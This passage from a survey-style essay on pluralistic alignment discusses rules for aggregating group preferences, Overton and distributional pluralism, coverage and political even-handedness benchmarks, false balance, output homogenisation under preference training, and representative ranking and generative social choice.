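Here $\alpha=0$ gives the average and minus infinity gives the minimum. At $\alpha=-5$, the first policy in the example scores 0.43 and the second 0.33, so the tiny gain no longer decides which policy scores higher. At $\alpha=-50$ it does again. Each group still counts equally whatever its size, so a group of five people has as much weight as a group of 95.

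It is also unclear who would hold the veto, which could go to an indifferent group as easily as to extremists. Bradley-Terry choices depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would fit its choices equally well but could change which group is lowest. Developers therefore have to fix a common starting point, for example by measuring every group's gain over the starting model. A group that barely cares which answer it gets will then gain little from any change and may stay lowest. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise find that the worst-off group is the one whose preferences favour particular answers least.

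In experiments so far, small groups have gained too little from maximin training. When a group supplies 1% of the data, its effective veto is based on a poor estimate of what its members want. Better estimates would make the objection to this veto more pressing, so a softened rule with a minimum group size seems a sensible precaution.

### Preferences that should not count

Some groups have preferences that no aggregation rule should satisfy. Suppose 3% of users want an assistant to express contempt for an ethnic minority. Averaging usually gives them little influence, but a maximin rule may identify them as the worst-off group because the model refuses, and the model will then be trained to raise their reward.

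Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up everyone's utility, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he argued for excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He reasoned that we have a reason to care about other people's preferences only because of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill cannot require us to help one person hurt another.

A developer can apply this idea as a fixed floor of values that rules out certain answers, whatever reward they would earn. The rule for combining groups then chooses among the remaining answers. Subtracting a penalty would be weaker, because enough approval could outweigh it. Factual accuracy could belong in the floor too. If a group believes that vaccines cause autism, its members will rate accurate answers poorly, and the worst-off rule would move the model towards the falsehood. People's preferences are relevant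 only to how an assistant explains the evidence.

One objection is that someone has to write the floor. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that humanity has not agreed on a list of values to train a model on. Moral relativists think no objective list is possible, while realists think one exists but cannot yet produce it. The paper's examples of contested questions include whether to break a promise to help someone in need, and whether to legalise abortion or euthanasia.

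That argument is strong against a long list but weaker against a short one. People who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that an assistant should not help anyone plan a murder. Leaving out the floor is also a value judgement, because it gives malicious preferences the same weight as any others. *Against Coercion* itself notes that human raters reward confidence and superficial formatting, so approval alone is a poor substitute for a list. Developers may add their own views to the floor and call them basic. To guard against this, they could publish the list and exclude any question on which large groups disagree after considering the same facts. Abortion and euthanasia would then be left to the rule that weighs the groups.

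## Answers that set out several views

When people disagree about values, an assistant can describe the main positions and leave the choice to the user, rather than pick a side or look for a compromise. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

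### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question in one response. A steerable model faithfully reflects a requested perspective, such as that of a libertarian or a Catholic theologian. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of that population supports the death penalty, about 70% of the model's responses do too.

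Each kind of pluralism suits a different task. A speechwriter needs a steerable model, and a researcher simulating a survey needs a distributional one. Overton pluralism is better for someone who wants to understand a dispute, because a user who asks a distributional model only once gets a single view, picked by chance.

Ordinary alignment training already moves models some way towards Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* examined why models seem to give less varied answers after this training. Much of the apparent loss of variety came from models dropping unhelpful material and writing longer answers, each covering what the model would have said over several attempts before alignment training.

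### What counts as a reasonable view

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding reasonable answers by surveying people, grouping similar replies, and then polling again to remove answers with too little support.

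Whoever runs this process strongly influences the result. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the list of views depends on who proposed them, who judged them defensible, and what happened when those judges disagreed. It suggests letting the list vary between groups instead of assuming everyone accepts the same one.

### One question, three answers

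Suppose a user who favours school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schools, asks whether the government should offer them. Suppose also that 40% of the public want vouchers for every family, 35% want none, 15% want them only for poor families, and 10% want parents to have a choice of public schools but not private ones.

One answer, meant to please the user, is that rich families can already choose a school and everyone else should be able to as well. Another, meant to find common ground, is that every child deserves a good school and that any school taking public money should publish its results. A third sets out the four positions, each with its best argument.

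One way to score these answers is by coverage, the share of views whose holders feel the answer represents them. Another version weights each view by the number of people who hold it.

| Answer | Views represented | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for vouchers | Vouchers for every family | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| States the common ground | None | 0 | 0 |
| Sets out the positions | All four | 1 | 1 |

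Nearly everyone might approve of a common-ground answer, but it scores zero on a coverage objective because nobody finds their own position in it. A bridging objective can therefore rank the same answers in the opposite order.

Coverage also doesn't account for length. An answer with twelve positions scores at least as well as one with four, even if readers don't finish it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which applies a coverage score to compromise statements written for simulated lawmakers, acknowledges that longer texts could inflate the score.

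### Whether people accept hearing the other side

One worry about the third answer is that every reader will find something in it to reject. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive policy issues. Each participant saw one AI answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it. The questions came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated.

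Participants rated their approval on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. GPT-5.4 wrote answers for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The table gives averages over all 20 issues and includes a few of the models' default answers for comparison.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
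|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side approved of the balanced answer only about 8% less than of an answer arguing its own case. On these figures, even maximising average approval would favour the balanced answer unless one side made up more than about 78% of users. Approval optimisation favours one-sided answers mainly when an assistant can tell which side the user is on.

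Balanced answers lost more approval on some issues. Compared with an answer arguing their own side, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower on abortion, and liberals' was 14% lower on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant complained that "There are not two sides of this coin" in response to the balanced answer on vouchers.

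Stray and colleagues propose a bridging objective called maximum equal approval. It rules out any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the remaining answers, it picks the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The balanced answer won on 60% of issues, so an answer that sets out both views is often the one both sides accept. But none of the eight candidates was a common-ground statement, so it is unclear whether a good compromise would have done better.

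Participants also rated whether they trusted the model and would use it again, and these ratings closely followed approval. Very low overall scores were rarer for balanced answers (4%) than for default answers (7%) or one-sided ones (14%). However, people on average rated an answer that argued only their own side as fairer than the balanced one, by at most 2%. Fairness ratings from people on one side of an issue are therefore a poor way to detect bias, as the earlier experiments with sycophantic chatbots also suggested.

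None of the seven rating questions tested what people had learned, although some participants wrote that an answer had introduced them to a new perspective. Participants also rated single answers to other people's questions. An 8% loss of approval might matter more to someone choosing an assistant to talk to every day.

### How much of the range models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a benchmark that uses human ratings to measure coverage. The published version reports on 1,208 Americans, recruited to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. The benchmark has 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on subjects such as family, work and religion.

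Each participant answered three questions in their own words, then rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their view. They also voted on other participants' statements. A version of the clustering method from Polis used these votes to sort people into groups with similar opinions, and the benchmark treats each group as one viewpoint. The coverage of an answer to question $x$ is

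$$\text{coverage}(x)=\frac{\text{number of groups with an average rating of at least 4}}{\text{number of groups}}$$

and a model's score is its average over the questions. On gun control, for example, participants fell into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them, for a coverage of 0.33, but those two groups contained 66% of participants. The other seven models represented none.

These are the scores after adjustment for differences between questions:

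| Model | All questions | Political questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.493 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.398 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.398 | 0.268 | 0.443 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.387 | 0.261 | 0.430 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.446 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.368 |

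DeepSeek V3 has the best overall score but the worst score on politics, so naming a single best model would not be very useful. Across all questions, only Gemma 3's score differed significantly from the average. Even counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it, coverage reaches only 0.69.

The low scores partly reflect how the benchmark defines a viewpoint. Only about 60 people answered each question, yet the political questions produced an average of 9.6 groups, and one about firing government workers produced 19. Some groups evidently contained a single person. An answer would have to satisfy each of these individuals to get a perfect score, although the original definition refers to "significant swaths". The weighted scores, which average 0.48, are less sensitive to this problem and are probably the better measure.

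Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that people in another study had tended to judge the models with higher coverage as more politically slanted. They see a possible trade-off between coverage and neutrality. The correlation is moderate (−0.41) and based on seven models, so it could easily be due to chance.

Because human studies are slow, they tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the resulting model scores and the human ones. However, each test replaced only one model's ratings and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores alone, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, largely because Gemini greatly overrated Claude. The automated scores for newer models,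 such as 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro, are therefore weak evidence.

Coverage can also change with what users reveal about themselves. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real people's comments into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer includes. Models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief, so a test whose questions reveal nothing about the user may overstate how many views an opinionated user will see.

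### From several models to one

An early way to increase coverage was to use several models. In Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, a main model works with smaller models that each represent a community. For an Overton answer, each smaller model writes from its community's perspective, and another model merges the results. This design makes it easy to add a missing community, but every answer requires running several models, and the merged text can only be as fair as the model that writes it.

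*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises this arrangement as slow and complex, and instead trains a single model to present several views. The developer then has to put those views into the training reward, where users can't see them.

A reward that scores each side separately can distinguish an answer that develops both positions from one that develops neither. A single left–right scale would put both answers in the middle. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria that a language model can score, including separate criteria for liberal argument and conservative argument.

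They then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. After fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers, three models gave more conservative answers, including on topics left out of training. The same method could correct a political lean or create one. Raising both weights would presumably reward answers that develop both sides.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

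Setting out several views would not help a user who wants a speech in favour of rent control. An assistant can still be even-handed if it would write an equally good speech against rent control for someone else.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, treat this as a training objective. Their method, Political Consistency Training, came out in May 2026. They test models on 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as socialism and capitalism, by asking for the case for and against each subject. A judge, GPT-5.5, then scores the answers on two measures:

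- Sentiment Consistency compares the answers to matching requests. The judge looks for differences in tone and framing, using a list of 38 techniques such as cherry-picking, and rates the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- Helpfulness Consistency rates whether each answer is helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful, and averages the ratings.

A model can score well on consistency at the expense of helpfulness, or the reverse. A model that hedges everything gives answers that match in tone but help nobody, while one that adopts whatever slant the user asks for gives answers that are each helpful but inconsistent with each other.

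"Helpfulness Consistency" is a misleading name, because an average does not measure consistency. A model that scored 100% on left-wing subjects and 60% on right-wing ones would get the same 80% as a model that scored 80% on both.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half ask how good or bad something is, and the model earns between −4 points for a refusal and 2 for a directly helpful answer. The other half simply ask about a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. Acting as judge, it then placed each new answer on a scale between them, and rated its helpfulness separately. The reward multiplies the points for the two ratings:

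| Position between the slanted answers | Broken or useless | Fence-sitting | Substantively helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| One step to either side | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| At either end | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A helpful answer with a slight slant therefore scores 6 points, more than the 4 points for a balanced answer that avoids the question. Adding the points instead would have given both answers 5.

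Training greatly improved both measures:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model had an advantage over the frontier models because its training used the same list of techniques as the test and similarly worded requests. Still, it had the highest average across the two measures under all four judges that Phan and colleagues tried, and it did well on a test from another developer. The method assumes that Gemini's two slanted answers are equally slanted. If one is more extreme, the midpoint moves towards it and the model learns to treat a biased answer as balanced.

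Instructions alone did much less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The model mostly became more cautious with everyone.

### Developers' own tests

AI companies have a political reason to publish such figures. In July 2025 the White House required AI from government contractors to be "ideologically neutral", and Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic promoting its neutrality that November, amid the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that OpenAI had said a month earlier that GPT-5 was less biased than its earlier models. OpenAI's test rates each answer separately for signs of bias, whereas Anthropic's compares answers to paired requests from opposing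 sides.

Anthropic's test counts a model as even-handed on a pair of opposing requests if it helps both sides equally well, or declines both when neither request is acceptable. The test separately records refusals and how often the model mentions opposing views. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports that in the company's November 2025 results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95%, Claude Opus 4.1 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

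Anthropic used its own models as graders and, to check them, had GPT-5 grade 250 prompts as well. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A model's score can evidently change a good deal depending on whether the grader counts such pairs as even-handed.

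Anthropic published the test, so others can run it. The most recent figures come from Phan and colleagues, who used it on 2026 models:

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 98% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 82% | 4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% |

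The models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored nearly the same here, whereas Anthropic's 2025 results put Claude ahead of GPT-5. The same models scored only about 40% on Sentiment Consistency. They mostly agreed to help both sides, but the judge still found differences in how they wrote for each.

### False balance

The main objection to all these methods is that they can make a weak position look as strong as a well-supported one. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, an answer that gives each side a paragraph is misleading. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say it arises when developers define the Overton window badly.

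Under the paper's definition, an answer is reasonable if it has either some evidence or many supporters, so a false belief can qualify by being popular. Coverage benchmarks make this worse, because people who hold the false belief will not feel represented by an answer that corrects them. Weighting views by popularity does not help, because a false belief held by a third of the public gets a third of the weight.

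Consistency training has a similar weakness. If only one of the left-leaning and right-leaning answers gets a fact right, their midpoint is partly wrong. Phan and colleagues say that their method affects only contested framing and leaves consensus positions alone. But their pairs of subjects include public figures such as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, who may not deserve equal amounts of criticism. A judge looking for symmetry may mark a model down for describing them differently, even when the difference is accurate.

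As one remedy, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they warned in 2024 that language models were poor at expressing such certainty. An answer has to keep support and certainty separate, since "a third of Americans believe this" and "the evidence is strongly against it" can both be true.

The other remedy is to set out several views only on questions of value. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes putting factual accuracy in the fixed floor that no group's preferences can override. Developers would check accuracy against outside benchmarks instead of users' approval, and pluralism would apply to legitimate trade-offs between values. Stray and colleagues likewise chose issues such as whether to tax carbon and left out questions such as whether the climate is changing.

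Most political questions mix fact and value. Whether school vouchers raise test scores is a question of fact, while how much parental choice matters compared with equal schooling is a question of value. A good answer would give one account of the evidence, including any real uncertainty, and then several positions on what to do. This is more honest than presenting two rival sets of facts, though someone still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to treat a question as settled.

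Separating facts from values seems the better remedy, because it removes false claims from the list of views instead of attaching a warning to them. It also means that a developer who rewards coverage should first exclude viewpoints that depend on a false claim, or the model will lose points for correcting that claim. Both remedies come from position papers, which do not test whether readers end up better informed.

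## Sets of answers and rankings that represent a population

An assistant can reflect a divided public without putting every view into each answer. It can give different answers on different occasions, which is the aim of distributional pluralism, or offer several answers at once. Preference training makes both harder because it concentrates a model's output on the few answers that score best.

### Why preference training narrows the output

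Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. If training maximises only expected reward, shifting probability from B to A always increases that reward, so the best policy is to give A every time.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents B from disappearing, but a 60–40 split can still become 98–2, as in the earlier calculation with pooled rewards. Training multiplies the starting model's odds of A by $(60/40)^{1/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The table shows how often the trained model gives A.

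| Penalty $\lambda$ | Starting model gives A 50% of the time | Starting model gives A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99% |

Only one cell matches the public, by coincidence. A starting model that already gives A 60% of the time overshoots at every setting, because the majority's preference makes training push the model further towards A.

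Giving every user the majority's preferred answer isn't obviously a mistake. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. If every user gets A, 60% get the answer they prefer. If the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the figure falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Brodkey and colleagues give a simpler case, with two answers and two equally common types of user, each of which values only a different one of the answers. Every fixed mix of answers has an average utility of one half, so variety doesn't change the average.

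Variety is useful when someone sees more than one answer. A user who asks twice has a 64% chance of seeing B at least once if the model matches the public, but only about a 4% chance if it gives A 98% of the time. Variety also matters for a society in which millions of people ask the same few models the same question.

Errors in the reward model can narrow the output even when people have no overall preference. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. The scores of leading reward models matched the average human rating less well among answers that people had rated about equally. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers 0.3 higher, training with $\lambda$ at 0.1 makes that answer 20 times as likely as the other.

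### How similar are the answers?

Jiang and colleagues also directly measured how similar the answers were. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, and reported 25 models in detail. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though shared training could easily explain that.

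Some of the similarity in those scores is to be expected, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and some vocabulary. Answers to unrelated requests, whose similarity is between 0.1 and 0.2, are therefore too low a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but much less than the original scores suggest.

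The two papers also disagree about the best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% compared time to a river, only 3.3% to weaving, and the rest to many rarer things. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the models were still highly repetitive.

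It remains unclear whether people would give more varied answers. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect answers from people online, but discarded it because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers. Neither paper shows that preference training caused the repetition.

### A narrower range of values than people have

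In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied values by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They used two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from valuing economic and physical security ("survival") to valuing self-expression.

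For everyday requests such as travel advice, participants chose among four answers: two at opposite ends of a scale, a balanced one, and a default one from Llama 3.3. Participants varied widely within every country. All 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave English answers that leaned secular and self-expressive, and the range of these answers included only 41% of the participants' scores.

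The 41% figure counts people whose scores on both scales were at least as high as the lowest model scores, so it does not mean that everyone else disliked the models' answers. The main analysis also leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, which excludes some direct evidence that people liked what a model wrote. The lean also varied with the language of the request. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

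The narrow range of answers also causes a problem when developers collect preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, developers cannot tell from religious users' choices that they wanted a religious one. Separate reward models for each group will then capture little of this difference, however carefully developers combine the groups afterwards.

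### Putting the range back

The usual way to get varied candidates is to raise the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Zhang and colleagues found that higher temperatures did not reliably broaden the range of values. Even at a temperature of 1, only 15% of sets of four answers included a traditional one and 30% included a survival-oriented one, averaged across models.

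They then asked the model to write all four answers together and to make them "represent diverse values". Coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither. The models had evidently learned about these values but did not express them by default. Each answer is conditioned on the ones before it, which makes a similar answer less likely. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling.

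The new candidates also made better training data. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama models to favour each of the four values, using the same prompts with different sets of candidates. When the candidates came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the target value better than the original model only about half the time, which is about what chance would produce. When one model wrote the candidates together, the rate rose to between 70% and 90%. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results. It judged only which answer fitted the value better, so these figures don't measure any loss in overall quality.

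Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the same candidates for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see directly where people disagree.

A related technique is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each, then have software pick one at random according to those probabilities. A model that would give answer A 98% of the time might still be able to report, when asked, that the public splits 60–40. This requires no retraining, but it depends on accurate estimates from the model, which also has to write several answers to deliver one. An answer may also have a low probability because it is bad.

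Other methods change the training itself. From a pool of answers to one prompt, Diverse Preference Optimization takes a rare answer among the good ones as the example to imitate, and a common answer among the poor ones as the example to avoid. Suppose seven of ten metaphors for time are rivers, the best of which scores 9 out of 10, and one is a candle, which scores 7.5. Ordinary training would favour the best river, but if every answer above 7 counts as good, this method favours the candle. Lowering the cutoff allows more variety but lets the model learn from weaker answers, while raising it may leave only rivers to choose from.

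Spectrum Tuning trains a model to match a known distribution of answers. The standard measure of fit for this kind of training is the cross-entropy,

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the proportion of the target population that gives answer $y$ and $q(y)$ is the model's probability of giving it. The measure is lowest when the two are equal. For a 60–40 split it is 0.67 if the model also splits 60–40, and 1.58 if the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. Unlike reward maximisation, this objective penalises a model for ignoring the minority. It works best for survey questions, where the distribution is known. Nobody knows the correct distribution of wedding speeches, and matching a public that holds a false belief means stating the falsehood in proportion.

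### New words or new views?

A model can produce varied text without producing varied opinions. Three answers that defend school vouchers in the voices of a lawyer, a parent and a poet express the same viewpoint, but many measures of diversity would still give them a high score because their wording differs so much.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective one described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings varied rose from 44 to 120. But the average number of distinct ideas, adjusted for how common each one was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

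The rewording reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the proportion of answers that could not be classified roughly doubled, from 20% to at least 39%, which makes the ideas harder to count. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the answers were good.

Developers who want a range of viewpoints need to measure viewpoints, not just differences in wording. Zhang and colleagues did this by classifying each answer's values. Training methods that reward rarity have the same problem, because a measure based only on wording counts a paraphrase as rare.

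### A fair share of a ranked list

When a platform shows several comments or answers at once, it can try to include something that each large group supports. Economists and computer scientists who study voting have a minimum standard for this, called justified representation. Suppose there are $n$ people and $k$ slots on the list. The standard applies to every group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve at least one item in common. The list meets the standard if at least one member of each such group approves something on it.

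Suppose 100 people form two blocs, with 60 in A and 40 in B, and nobody approves anything from the other bloc. With three slots, a group needs at least 34 people to have a claim to representation. B is large enough, so a list of three A comments fails the standard. With two slots, a group needs 50 people, so B has no claim and A may take both. With one slot, only a group that includes everybody has a claim. The standard is therefore little help to Community Notes in deciding whether to attach a particular note.

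It is a weak standard in other ways too. With ten slots, a single B comment satisfies it, though B's proportional share would be four. Some members of a group may also get nothing. With three slots, if seven members of B approve something on the list, the other 33 may be left out because they are too few to have a claim of their own.

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, combine this standard with whatever score a platform already uses by picking the highest-scoring list that satisfies justified representation. The invented example below shows why a bridging score may need such a constraint. It uses the same blocs as before, but there are now three mild comments, all approved by the same 20 members of A and 6 members of B. The bridging rule is maximin, applied to the two blocs' approval rates.

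| Rule for choosing three comments | Comments chosen | People who approve at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | Three from A | 60 |
| Maximin | Three mild | 26 |
| Maximin with justified representation | One from A, one from B, one mild | 100 |

Maximin scores the partisan comments at zero and the mild ones at 15%, so it fills the list with mild comments that most people in both blocs don't like. The constraint brings back one partisan comment from each side.

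Representation has a price, which Revel and colleagues define as the best possible total score divided by the best total score under the constraint. In the example it is 3, because only one of the three comments still earns anything. If the public divides into $\gamma$ groups and the members of each group all approve some comment in common, the price is at most

$$\frac{k}{k-\gamma}$$

for lists with more slots than groups. With two groups, the limit falls from 3 for a list of three comments to 1.25 for a list of ten. A platform with room for a long list can therefore afford representation much more easily than one that highlights two or three comments.

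### Ranking comments on campus protests

Revel and colleagues tested the idea on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a platform where participants answer open questions and vote on each other's answers. The comments came from two sessions of about 300 people each, with ten questions in total. For each question, they selected eight comments using three scores: the number of approvals, the lowest approval rate among left, centre and right, and a text classifier's score for qualities such as curiosity and respect.

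To meet the standard, the algorithm first adds comments until no group with a claim to representation is left out, then fills the remaining slots by score. The first step never took more than two comments.

| Score | Questions that met the standard without the constraint | People with nothing they approve, before and after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 3 of 10 | 18%, 5% | 1.05 |
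| Diverse approval | 5 of 10 | 15%, 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 10 of 10 | 4%, 2% | 1.18 |

Diverse approval left out nearly as many people as a simple count did. Adding the constraint cut the number of people left out by almost three quarters and lowered the total score by about 6%. The classifier's larger drop in score is misleading, because its lists already met the standard and could have stayed as they were. The score dropped because the algorithm takes a shortcut and chooses representative comments first.

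The real effect could be smaller. Most participants had voted on only a few comments, so the analysis used software to predict their other votes, and nobody saw the new rankings. A social media platform would also have to decide whose approval counts, and would probably have to infer approval from likes.

Justified representation has one practical advantage over diverse approval: nobody has to define the groups. Any set of people who approve the same comment can count as a group, so the relevant groups change with the subject. Revel and colleagues imagine a forum for fans of two rival basketball teams, where the only posts that both sides like are about a man who played for both. A bridging rule would fill the page with posts about him, whereas justified representation would give each set of fans something about its own team.

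The same openness lets a large enough group claim a slot for an abusive or false comment. With eight slots, an eighth of the users is enough. A platform would have to remove such comments before applying the rule.

The rule also doesn't guarantee a range of subjects. In the earlier example of a feed filled with gardening articles, 85% of the left and 80% of the right approved the article about tomatoes. The people who didn't approve it are too few to claim one of three slots, so a feed with nothing about abortion would satisfy the rule.

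### Writing a representative set

Ranking can only choose among comments that people have already written. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a short list of statements, each meant to capture the views of an equal share of the public. These statements may contradict each other, whereas the Habermas Machine and similar systems look for one statement that a whole group can accept. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method of its kind so far with a provable guarantee of representation.

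To choose five statements for 100 people, the process looks for the statement that some group of 20 would support most strongly, measured by the lowest rating in the group. It adds that statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search with the other 80. A language model writes the statements and predicts how each person would rate them.

The result satisfies a stricter standard, balanced justified representation. Each statement must represent the same number of people. In addition, no group large enough to deserve a statement may have an alternative that every member rates above some level while rating their own assigned statement below it. With the 60–40 blocs, ordinary justified representation would allow four statements from A and one from B. The balanced version requires three and two, because otherwise 20 members of B would be assigned a statement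 from A.

Fish and colleagues give each person one statement that expresses their whole view, rather than summing their partial agreement with several. They argue that summing partial agreement would produce "vague, inoffensive statements", which is also a common complaint about bridging.

Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion policy, using written opinions from 100 Americans to produce five statements. A second sample of 100 then rated the statements. When each rater was matched to one statement, with 20 raters per statement, 84 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels. Only one chose a level below "well". This is a strong result for such a divisive subject, particularly because the raters had not contributed the opinions used to produce the statements.

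The guarantee assumes that the language model answers perfectly, which it does not. In tests on the first sample, its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on the seven-level scale. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how the guarantee weakens as errors grow. For example, if the model's statements attract only half as much support as the best possible ones, a group must be twice as large for the guarantee to protect it.

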